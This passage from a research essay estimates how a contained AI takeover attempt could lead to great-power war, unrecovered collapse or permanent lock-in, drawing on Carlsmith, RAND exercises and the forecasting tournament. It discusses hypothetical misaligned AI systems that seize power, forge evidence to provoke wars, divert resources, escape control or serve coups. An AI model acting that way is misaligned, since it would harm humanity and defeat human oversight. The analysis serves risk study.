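Small failures are hard to classify because most of them involve no attempt to gain power, as when a chatbot spreads false medical advice or a group of trading programs crashes a market. But premise 4 concerns the damage that systems do *collectively*, and Carlsmith writes that the misaligned behaviour of many uncoordinated systems can add up to a catastrophe that no single system caused. If thousands of AI agents each diverted a little money or computing power from their owners, the case would be in scope, and it would be direct if those agents gradually came to run the economy and humans could no longer remove them. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives gradual takeovers driven by competition as an example of AI risks with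 structural causes, so an event that counts as direct in this scheme can be structural in another.

The counterfactual question causes most of the disagreement about the intrusion, the race and the emergency government. In the intrusion case, the two states may have been so close to war that any serious incident would have started it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a "cybersecurity dilemma", in which states feel pressure to break into each other's networks before a crisis and to escalate quickly once it begins. They compare structural causes to the steepness of a slope, which may explain an avalanche better than the event that set it off. A steep slope doesn't always produce an avalanche, so the forecaster still has to judge how likely the war would have been without the intrusion, even though a sorter who accepts the comparison might say that the intrusion hardly mattered.

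A race is hard to score because its classification depends on what it leads to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that competitive pressure often acts through other mechanisms, such as less testing or earlier deployment, and doesn't start a disaster by itself. If states hurry and build a second misaligned system that takes over, the case is direct. If one state bombs another's data centres and the conflict becomes nuclear, it is indirect. In either case, the race may have been accelerating before the episode. Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which each competitor's risk-taking pushes the others to take more risk. Such a loop can start without a contained episode, so only the extra risk that the episode added belongs in *r*.

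Sorters would disagree about whether the emergency government's leaders would have seized power anyway. A party that had planned a takeover for years might have used a riot or an economic crisis as its pretext instead. If officials invented the AI incident, no AI sought power and the case is out of scope, though the public may never know. Sorters could also disagree about the definition of existential catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues propose that existential risk should mainly mean the risk of extinction, because most of the debate about AI concerns extinction. Their definition would exclude a permanent dictatorship and a collapse with survivors. Anyone adding indirect pathways to Carlsmith's figure has to use his broader definition, because otherwise the two parts of the sum would measure different things.

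The control question is hardest to answer in the case where an AI system provokes a war. Suppose the system forges evidence of an attack, planning to take over factories and power stations while the armies fight, and the war destroys its own data centres. If people survive, the case is indirect. If everyone dies, some sorters would call the case direct, like the release of a virus, because the system killed humanity using human states as its weapon. A reasonable rule is to call the case direct if the system meant the war to destroy humanity's power, and indirect if the war went further than it planned. The emergency government raises a smaller version of this problem because its leaders might depend on AI systems for surveillance and policing. The leaders remain in control if the systems obey them, but the case is closer to direct if the systems could refuse orders and nobody could replace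 those systems.

Disagreement about control matters less than disagreement about the other two questions. Reclassifying a war from indirect to direct changes two terms in the formula by the same amount, and the changes cancel, so total risk stays the same. But deciding that no misaligned power-seeking occurred, or that the war would have happened anyway, removes the case from the estimate.

### Whether the boundary misleads

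Some researchers doubt that AI risk should be divided by cause. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or permanent decline. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh thinks the literature has concentrated on decisive risk and cites Carlsmith's report as an example.

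In her main example, set in 2040, AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments and companies watch nearly everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems could have destroyed civilization alone, but together they left it unable to survive the attack.

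The three questions give no clear answer for this scenario, because Kasirzadeh doesn't specify who or what launched the cyberattack. If criminals or a hostile state did, the catastrophe is out of scope. If misaligned AI systems attacked the grids in an attempt to gain power, the attack was a contained episode and the collapse was indirect. In both versions society has the same weaknesses and the same number of people die. Her objection has some force, because a boundary that depends on this one detail does little to explain why the catastrophe happened.

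But her distinction differs from that between direct and indirect pathways. A slow takeover by many competing AI systems would make all six of Carlsmith's premises true, so it would be direct but not decisive in her sense. A nuclear war that starts within hours of an AI intrusion would be abrupt but indirect. A forecaster estimating *r* therefore can't treat "accumulative" as another word for "indirect".

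Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI can add to existential risk without human-level systems or any takeover. They treat existing AI as a risk factor, something that raises the probability of existential catastrophe without being its final cause. They diagram causal paths from present and near-term AI, through its effects on society, to known sources of existential risk. In one path, AI increases tension between states, which raises the chance of a great-power war and of the use of nuclear or biological weapons. In another, an AI arms race leads to weaker safety work and then to misaligned general AI. Surveillance technology can lead to a stable repressive regime, and social media algorithms can make it harder for people to agree on a response to a pandemic or to climate change.

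They tentatively conclude that AI's effect on relations between states deserves the most attention, because it bears on five of the six sources of risk in the map, while surveillance bears on only one. But they call any such deduction speculative at best. The map doesn't show how much risk each path carries, so a single path could carry more than all the others combined.

None of the arrows that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe in their map leads from misaligned general AI to anything else. Their map therefore omits the contained episode in which a failed takeover sets off a nuclear war, as does Carlsmith's product. Adding it to the map would take only one arrow, from misaligned AI to relations between states, because existing arrows already lead from there to nuclear war. The path through the arms race needs no new term in Carlsmith's formula. He already considers competition when he estimates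 whether people will deploy misaligned systems, so adding it again would count the same risk twice.

One reply to both papers is that an estimate for one cause still needs a boundary. Militaries, banks and news organisations will probably all use AI by 2070, so it will have contributed in some way to almost any catastrophe. An estimate of "catastrophes involving AI" might then differ little from an estimate of all existential risk. Someone who funds research on preventing misaligned power-seeking needs to know how much risk would disappear if the research succeeded. The counterfactual question is designed to measure that, and it can do so even when the power-seeking was only one of several causes.

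This reply is correct for an estimate of one cause, but it doesn't justify adding several estimates. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a war that requires both an AI intrusion and public anger that disinformation has made impossible to calm. An estimate for misaligned power-seeking should include the whole 1 percent, and so should an estimate for disinformation, because preventing either cause would prevent the war. Adding the two estimates counts the same war twice, giving 2 percent instead of 1. Anyone who sums separate estimates therefore needs a rule for cases that fit more than one category.

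A boundary can also leave some catastrophes with no estimate, which Kasirzadeh calls the "risk fragmentation problem". If criminals launched the cyberattack in her scenario, a forecaster who follows Carlsmith would leave the collapse to misuse researchers, who might be estimating only the risk of engineered pandemics. Nobody would then have estimated the probability of the collapse, even if each group had a good reason for its boundary. A forecaster can reduce this danger by listing the excluded cases and naming the kind of estimate that should include them.

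The argument that accumulative risk is *large* is weaker. Kasirzadeh writes that there is no inherent reason to think accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, but she supports this claim with a scenario and general points about complex systems, and she accepts that the risk is hard to quantify. To the objection that past civilizations collapsed without any permanent loss to humanity, she answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

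Accumulated harm still affects *r*, because it determines the condition of the world in which a contained episode happens. If the episode never prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, *r* is the chance of an existential catastrophe with the episode minus the chance without it. With strong institutions, those chances might be 3 and 1 percent, which makes *r* 2 percent. With badly weakened institutions, they might be 20 and 5 percent, which makes *r* 15 percent. In a world already close to collapse, they might be 90 and 85 percent, and *r* falls to 5 percent because some other shock would probably have had the same result. A forecaster who imagines today's governments dealing with the episode could therefore estimate *r* too high or too low. Carlsmith's premises allow the episode to happen as late as 2070, after decades in which the harms that Kasirzadeh describes may have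 grown worse or people may have learned to manage them.

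## Estimating the chance of war and unrecovered collapse

A contained episode leads to an existential catastrophe through war only if several more things happen:

1. The episode causes a great-power war that would not otherwise have happened.
2. The war escalates to large-scale use of nuclear or biological weapons.
3. Those weapons kill everyone, or do enough damage to make civilization collapse.
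4. If anyone survives the collapse, humanity never recovers from it.

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of these steps gives the part of *r* that comes from war. Suppose, for illustration, that an episode adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a great-power war, that 30 percent of such wars escalate, and that 3 percent of the escalated wars end in extinction or a collapse without recovery. The result is 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.045 percent, or about 1 in 2,200. Published estimates can replace only some of these inputs.

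### When a catastrophe becomes existential

Most of the reduction in that example comes from the 3 percent, which separates a terrible war from a permanent loss. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki give a formula for this separation:

P(E and C) = *p*cat × (1 − *Q*cat)

The first term of the paper's sum for total risk depends on *p*cat, the probability of the catastrophe C, and *Q*cat, the probability of avoiding every existential outcome in E if C occurs. E contains three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse, and the loss of all meaningful human influence over the future. In the illustrative example where C is an escalated war, *p*cat is 1.5 percent and *Q*cat is 97 percent.

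E can occur even if humanity survives. A war could leave billions of people alive under a victor that nobody can ever remove, although that outcome belongs in an estimate of lock-in. The three endpoints can overlap, so a forecaster can't calculate *Q*cat by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each one.

The Sienickis call the formula an accounting identity. It is true whatever the numbers are, and it gives the probability that C and E both occur, not the probability that C causes E. An estimate of *r* therefore has to use the *added* probability of catastrophe as *p*cat.

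The forecaster also has to choose where C begins. If C is the escalated war, 1 − *Q*cat covers both the chance of collapse and the chance of never recovering. If C is the collapse, *p*cat is smaller and 1 − *Q*cat is larger. The product doesn't change, but two forecasters who both say "3 percent" for one of the factors may mean very different things.

Permanence is the hardest part to establish. The Sienickis point out that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. A society that still has no industry 300 years after a war may rebuild it in the next 300. Anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent needs to explain what would keep preventing recovery, and evidence of how bad the war was doesn't explain that.

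*Q*cat can also fall while the world becomes safer. Suppose a crisis hotline between two governments prevents most of the wars that humanity would have recovered from, but few of the worst ones. The chance of an escalated war might fall from 1.5 to 0.6 percent while 1 − *Q*cat, the chance that such a war is existential, rises from 3 to 6 percent. Total risk would then fall from 0.045 to 0.036 percent.

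### Routes from an AI emergency to a war

Nobody has seen a contained episode, so the evidence on whether one would cause a war consists of arguments and crisis exercises. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a similar category, "bounded" loss of control, in which an AI system does great damage and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. They don't estimate how likely such events are. Their most severe category includes only permanent events of maximal severity, such as human extinction, so a bounded event that sets off a fatal war between humans doesn't clearly fit any of their categories.

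An AI intrusion could lead to war if the victim mistakenly blamed a rival state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure may be hard to trace, which raises the risk of escalation between great powers. The warning is about terrorists and other human attackers, but a rogue AI system would pose the same problem. The problem might be worse in that case, because investigators would first suspect the governments and groups they already distrust.

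Their main proposal adds to the confusion. They argue that the leading AI powers already live under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They describe a ladder of possible actions:

- espionage against developers
- covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour)
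- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- physical strikes on data centres
- wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A misaligned system trying to gain resources or resist shutdown could act in ways that resemble several of these. If it disabled a power plant, the victim might think a rival had escalated to open cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide covert sabotage, so a government whose own AI system has escaped might reasonably suspect that a foreign agency had corrupted it.

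A state might also strike another's data centres deliberately. If copies of a rogue system are running in a rival's territory and the rival can't or won't shut them down, a government that expects the copies to spread has a motive to destroy the hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough. They recommend building large data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance what each step on the escalation ladder means, so that neither side misreads a limited attack. Those measures would also help after a contained episode, as long as governments had adopted them beforehand and the communication channels still worked.

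Fear about who controls a rival's AI is a third motive for attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's survival is threatened whether its rival loses or keeps control of a powerful AI system. This makes the fear unusually hard to calm, even after a contained episode. A government that admits the system is still loose invites its neighbours to intervene, but if it announces that engineers have regained control, they may conclude that it now commands a system that has just done a trillion dollars of damage.

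History gives some reason to expect restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. But in those cases leaders had years to think, and their countries had not just suffered an attack they couldn't explain.

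The fourth route runs through warning and command systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites work by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, on how military AI could affect nuclear stability through misperception, competitive pressure and shorter decision times. A contained episode could have all three effects at once. The rogue system might damage satellite ground stations or military communications, and the effort to stop it might disconnect others. Commanders who have lost contact with part of their nuclear forces can't tell whether an AI system, a cautious engineer or an enemy broke the connection.

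The threat of sabotage might prevent some contained episodes by slowing the race that produces dangerous systems. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to be fairly stable. Barnett and Scher (2025) are more doubtful in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours building the means for an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development. They rate the risk of war as high if states rely on threats of sabotage or if the United States races to establish control over AI, medium if governments intervene little, and low if governments coordinate a halt. They worry that the threat of sabotage deters only while states can see into each other's projects and disable them, conditions that could disappear as the technology changes.

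These ratings are judgements without probabilities, and they cover the whole risk of AI-related war, most of which doesn't need a contained episode. Still, they suggest that how much an episode adds to the risk of war depends heavily on the world in which it happens. States that already expect sabotage will attribute a blackout to a hostile act much sooner than states that run joint inspections.

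### What players did in crisis exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the exercise that comes closest to a contained episode. The researchers ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Across the four groups, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. In each two-hour session, the participants played the senior national security committee that advises the US president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

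The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are under way around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible. After the players discuss what to do, the scenario moves forward a week. They learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The agents' motives are unknown and they don't communicate.

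The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They said an attack by China would be an act of war and call for a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. The players saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

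Uncertainty about further attacks made the participants favour more aggressive and disruptive action. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military command and communications. A rival government that knew only that the United States was under attack might see a sudden change in American command systems as preparation for war, even if the change looked safe from Washington. The exercise had no foreign team to show how a rival would react.

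This result shows what the added chance of war depends on, but not how large it is. The same event led players towards confrontation or cooperation depending on whether they knew an AI system was responsible, which they didn't in the first round. The danger is therefore concentrated in the period before investigators identify the AI system and other governments believe them. In the exercise, the facilitators ended that period after a week by announcing the answer. In a real crisis the investigation might take longer, and a rival might dismiss the announcement as a cover story for an attack by the accuser's own forces.

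The exercise was also limited in that two hours left little time for a crisis to develop, analysts outnumbered officials, and saying one would treat an attack as an act of war is different from starting a war. It was part of a larger series, which Girven puts at 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report on a different scenario from the series, found that players who believed the first country to build human-level general AI would gain a lasting advantage called for a more aggressive response. A contained episode could strengthen that belief by showing how much such a system can do.

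*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so it involved misuse but no loss of control. Without agreed thresholds for a national emergency, the officials spent time debating what kind of crisis they faced instead of responding to it. They also depended on the developer for information about its own model, and found international negotiation too slow. A government in that position would struggle to convince a nuclear-armed neighbour of anything within days.

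### How often great powers fight, and how far they escalate

The baseline for the added war risk is the ordinary rate of great-power war, which is between 1 and 2 percent a year based on historical counts. Two world wars since 1900 give a rate of about 1.6 percent. Counting only from 1945 gives zero wars in 81 years, but that doesn't prove the risk is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for short records, adds one imaginary year with a war and one without, which gives 1 in 83, or 1.2 percent.

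The record of wars is too short to show whether nuclear weapons and trade have made great-power war much less likely than these figures imply, as some people think. In 2018, the statistician Aaron Clauset analyzed interstate wars since 1823 and found that the peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before we could tell from the data whether it reflected a real change or a lucky run.

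No published estimate gives the effect of a contained episode on this rate, so a forecaster has to choose a multiplier. If an episode doubles a 1.2 percent annual risk for one year, it adds 1.2 percentage points. If it makes a 1.6 percent annual risk five times as high for two years, it adds about 12 points. The illustrative example uses 5 points, which is between these. An episode could also lower the risk, since the RAND players wanted to cooperate with China once they knew that an AI system was responsible.

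For escalation, the most useful numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists on each risk made forecasts, argued with each other, and revised their answers. These were their median probabilities for the period up to 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

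| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens | Specialists | 3% | 1% | 33% |

The last column is calculated from the medians. It is only a rough guide, because the person with the median answer on catastrophe may not be the person with the median answer on extinction.

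The nuclear catastrophe figures can also be used to estimate the chance that a great-power war escalates to nuclear catastrophe. At the historical rate of 1.2 percent a year, the chance of at least one such war between 2022 and 2100 is about 61 percent. If every nuclear catastrophe happened in a great-power war, the chance of escalation would be 4 ÷ 61, or about 7 percent, for the superforecasters, and 13 percent for the specialists. If the forecasters put the chance of war at only 30 percent, these figures would rise to 13 and 27 percent. The illustrative 30 percent chance of escalation is therefore somewhat above what the tournament supports, although a war that begins with damaged warning systems might well be more likely to escalate than an ordinary one.

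Biological escalation is less likely in the tournament forecasts, but the specialists thought it would be far more dangerous if it happened. One reason, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, is that a pathogen copies itself, so a small release can become a worldwide disaster. Armies usually avoid weapons that will infect their own people. But even a contained episode might destroy the laboratory security and public health systems that would normally stop an accidental release. Neither the RAND exercise nor the European ones tested this possibility.

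### Extinction, collapse and recovery

World War II killed about 75 million people, or 3 percent of the world's population, so even a war ten times as deadly in relative terms would leave 70 percent of humanity alive. Extinction would require some additional mechanism. For nuclear war, the usual candidate is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail for years. Luisa Rodriguez, who has researched nuclear risk and collapse, put the chance of a severe nuclear winter after a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at about 11 percent. The figure depends on the climate modelling being accurate, which is disputed.

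Her number is a check on the illustrative example. If only severe nuclear winters could lead to a permanent loss, 27 percent of them would have to do so for the overall figure to reach 3 percent. Few people who think recovery is likely would accept a share that high.

RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, led by Michael Vermeer, looked for a scenario in which AI would be a definite extinction threat. It covered nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). According to the summary in ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers judged nuclear war an unlikely route to extinction and pandemics a bigger threat. They took geoengineering more seriously than the climate risks people usually discuss. The Sociable quotes their conclusion that mass-producing extremely powerful greenhouse gases would be "a true extinction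 threat", but they thought nobody could do this on the necessary scale by accident.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI system doesn't need one decisive blow, because once humans had lost control it would have billions of years to kill the survivors. This is a good objection when AI systems have won, but it doesn't apply to the contained branch, where no AI system is in charge after the war. The states that fought the war wanted to survive, and no enemy is hunting the people left alive in Argentina or New Zealand. RAND's scepticism about extinction therefore applies better to indirect pathways than to the takeovers its study was mainly about.

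Rodriguez reached a similar conclusion by considering very small surviving populations. In one case, 99.99 percent of people die, leaving about 800,000. If they live in 80 separate groups and each group has a 90 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. With 800 groups, each would need a 99 percent chance of dying out for a similar risk.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Groups living through the same nuclear winter face the same failed harvests, and a pathogen could reach many of them. If there is a 1 percent chance that a single cause kills every group, the risk of extinction is slightly above 1 percent, more than 40 times the figure for independent groups. The calculation shows that separate local disasters are very unlikely to cause human extinction, but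 it is little help in estimating the risk from shared ones.

Rodriguez gave low estimates of the chance that collapse would lead directly to extinction within decades, but those estimates don't cover whether the survivors' descendants would ever rebuild an advanced civilization. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors would farm again, probably with the help of seeds, tools and books from before the war. The Black Death killed about half of Europe's population without ending European civilization.

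There is much less evidence about whether industry would recover. An industrial revolution has started only once, and it relied on coal that people could dig out with simple tools. Much of that coal is gone. Survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities and might use charcoal or hydroelectric power, but no society has industrialised from scratch that way. A pessimist could add that a poorer world might stay divided and violent for so long that another disaster destroys it. An optimist could reply that recovery has no deadline. A society with even a 1 percent chance per century of starting an industrial revolution is more likely than not to do so within 7,000 years, provided that the chance persists and nothing else kills everyone first.

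The disagreement is therefore about whether a collapse could create a *lasting* obstacle to recovery, and no experiment or historical case tests this directly. Someone convinced that salvage and repeated attempts would allow recovery might give a 0.1 percent chance that an escalated war ends in permanent loss, while someone who thinks industrialization can't happen twice might say 30 percent.

### The chain with sourced numbers

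The tournament forecasts can replace two of the illustrative inputs. The added chance of war has no published source, so it stays at 5 points in each column:

| Step | Illustrative | Superforecasters | Nuclear specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of great-power war | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Chance that war escalates | 30% | 7% | 13% |
| Chance that escalation ends in permanent loss | 3% | 1.9% (extinction only) | 6.9% (extinction only) |
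| Contribution to *r* | 0.045% | 0.006% | 0.045% |

The specialists' result matches the illustrative one by coincidence, combining a lower chance of escalation with a higher chance of extinction. In both forecast columns, the probability of nuclear catastrophe cancels out because one step multiplies by it and the next divides by it. Each result is therefore the extinction forecast divided by the chance of war and multiplied by the 5 points.

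These columns leave out collapses that have survivors but no recovery. If 5 percent of nuclear catastrophes end that way, the specialists' figure rises from 0.045 to about 0.08 percent, and the superforecasters' from 0.006 to about 0.02 percent. The 5 percent is an unsourced guess, yet it contributes more to the superforecasters' total than their extinction forecast does.

To see which step matters most, a forecaster can vary one input at a time and keep the others at their illustrative values:

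| Input varied | Range | Resulting contribution to *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of war | 1 to 12 points | 0.009% to 0.11% |
| Chance of escalation | 7% to 30% | 0.01% to 0.045% |
| Chance of permanent loss | 0.1% to 30% | 0.0015% to 0.45% |

Views about permanent loss change the answer by a factor of 300, compared with 12 for the added chance of war and about 4 for escalation. Two people who agree about how governments would behave after an AI disaster can still disagree greatly about *r* if they disagree about whether industrial civilization could restart. More crisis exercises would narrow the range for war, but they can't settle whether civilization could recover.

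The table uses one average number for each step, which can make the total too low. Suppose one contained episode in ten is severe. A severe episode adds 40 percentage points to the chance of war, half of those wars escalate, and 10 percent of the escalated wars end in permanent loss, partly because the episode has already wrecked power grids and supply chains. The other nine episodes add 1 point each, with a 25 percent chance that a resulting war escalates and a 2 percent chance that an escalated war ends in permanent loss. A forecaster who averages each input over all ten episodes gets 4.9 points, 27.5 percent and 2.8 percent, which multiply to about 0.04 percent. Calculating the two kinds of episode separately and weighting them by frequency gives about 0.2 percent, roughly five times as much, nearly all of it from the severe episodes. The escalation and recovery estimates should therefore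 describe the episodes that are likely to start a war, which may be very different from typical ones.

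## Estimating the chance of lock-in

A contained episode can also lead to an existential catastrophe without a war or any deaths after the AI system has stopped. Suppose the two nuclear-armed states in the opening case don't go to war. The authorities restore the grid, put every large data centre under one agency, and let only that agency run AI systems powerful enough to catch another rogue one. Fifty years later, the agency also controls the army and the courts. Most people live comfortably, but nobody outside the agency will ever be able to change anything important.

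Whether survivors could restart industry, which mattered most in the estimate for war, makes no difference here. Lock-in depends on politics and on how long an order can last. The chain has three steps:

1. The episode leads to a political order that would not otherwise have existed.
2. The order lasts long enough to shape most of humanity's future.
3. The order is bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

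At least three kinds of order could complete this chain. A government might take emergency control of AI and never give it up. Humans might share power with AI systems they can't remove. Or states might impose a ban so durable that it rules out most good futures.

### Why an AI-run institution might last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that the short lives of past regimes are a poor guide to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do all the relevant work at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century. Past states fell because outsiders intervened, leaders died, new technology changed what people valued, or their own people rebelled. An institution staffed by loyal AI systems might avoid all of these threats. Finnveden et al. think it could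 pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Such an institution first has to store its goals without loss. If random damage strikes stored copies independently, the chance that it corrupts a majority of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Keeping the copies far apart prevents a local disaster from destroying them all. The institution could also store an AI system that has learned the founders' views in detail, and start a fresh copy for each new question. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But a perfect copy still has to judge situations that the founders never imagined, and its answer might depend on the order in which it receives the arguments.

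The AI systems also have to keep pursuing the stored goals, and Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that they would. A system that keeps learning may change its values, especially if it holds them as humans seem to, as a mix of habits and intuitions. They suggest resetting systems often, having unchanged copies supervise the ones that have learned more, and taking majority votes to cancel random errors. An institution that still feared change could stop its systems from considering troublesome arguments, or halt philosophy and technology altogether. Finnveden and colleagues know of no convincing objection to the possibility of total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

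Lock-in by humans assumes that someone can align the AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues think it needs only an easier version of alignment, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could ban faster rivals while it checked its own systems slowly and expensively. On the contained branch, however, Carlsmith's premise 3 is true, so alignment has proved hard, and misaligned systems have just done a trillion dollars of damage. A government that wrongly believes it has solved alignment may hand power to its own AI systems, which would make premise 5 true and put the catastrophe on the direct pathway. Lock-in by humans therefore requires that alignment was too hard before the episode but became manageable soon after it.

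Finnveden and colleagues also assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power, and they argue that it could then afford to watch everyone. In 2022, it cost about 10 dollars an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to a human brain's, and they expected the price to keep falling. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a hack that a decentralized world would survive might cause worldwide failure in a centralized one. MacAskill thinks an order could last without a single dominant power if defence became much easier than attack, or if AI systems enforced treaties between states.

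Even if lock-in is feasible, someone has to want it. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost no one would choose to build an institution they could never change. MacAskill expects people to try, because rulers throughout history have tried to entrench themselves, and he argues that they needn't achieve permanence at once. A government that is secure for 10 years can use those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, until it reaches what he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

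To last indefinitely, a government has to make each period safer than the one before, not just longer. If its chance of surviving each period stays at 90 percent, it has about a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten, which cover about 10,000 years, and a 17 percent chance of lasting 1.3 million years. If the risk of failure instead starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the chance that it never fails is about 81 percent.

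In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his series of essays on AI and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it is mainly an argument about what people could build if they tried.

### From emergency control to permanent rule

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could gain that kind of power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI systems that obey one leader could replace these people. Developers could also build systems with secret loyalties, or a few officials could gain exclusive access to the best AI for planning, persuasion and weapons design.

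Davidson and colleagues expect that officials could demand exclusive access on security grounds, and a recent, contained AI disaster would make that demand much easier to justify. The officials might be sincere. According to Davidson and colleagues, one motive for seizing power is the belief that failing to do so would lead to a global catastrophe, and they think the people most likely to seize power start out wanting much less of it than they end up with. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, also includes a route without force, in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

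The same disaster could also make a coup harder. Davidson and colleagues point out that people are less likely to attempt one with AI systems that are obviously misaligned. After a trillion dollars of damage, many more systems would be suspected of misalignment. A government that responds by shutting down advanced AI gives up the means to rule without human supporters. It might still become a dictatorship, but its generals could overthrow it. Permanent rule is much more likely if the government keeps advanced AI while denying it to everyone else.

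Control of one country isn't enough for lock-in, because foreign powers could still intervene. Davidson and colleagues think a coup in the country that leads in AI could eventually give the plotters control of the world, and that treaties against interference might become permanent. A joint US-Chinese agency would have wider reach from the start. Players in RAND's crisis exercise wanted to cooperate once they knew a rogue AI agent was responsible, and such an agency could grow out of that cooperation. But it would be harder for a small group to capture, because the two governments would be watching each other.

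Elections, courts, strikes and disobedient soldiers can end emergency rule while the state still depends on people. Davidson and colleagues believe that safeguards could make the risk of a coup very low if people begin work on them early. For example, governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. An agency rushing to stop a rogue system might suspend these safeguards.

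Once the state no longer depends on people, the main remaining threats to it are foreign powers, failures in its own AI systems, and a ruler's change of mind. The ruler's death may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. However, they also cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession did more than anything else to change communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China.

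Visible opposition wouldn't show that such a regime is temporary. Greaves describes a dictatorship that AI has already made permanent, though only its inner circle knows. Everyone else still hopes to overthrow it, which is reasonable given their evidence.

### Dividing power with AI systems

In Carlsmith's harder cases, humans end up sharing power with an AI system that they can't or won't remove, or they confine it to a limited domain. Whether such an arrangement counts as a contained episode depends on how much power humans keep and for how long.

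One test is whether humans could still get their way on any important matter that the AI systems opposed. If human institutions survive only because the systems tolerate them, premise 5 is true. Humans would then be in a similar position to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which have territory but no power over the people who run it.

| Arrangement | Human power | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
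| An AI system holds one region and enough weapons to deter attack. Humans govern everywhere else. | Large | Contained branch |
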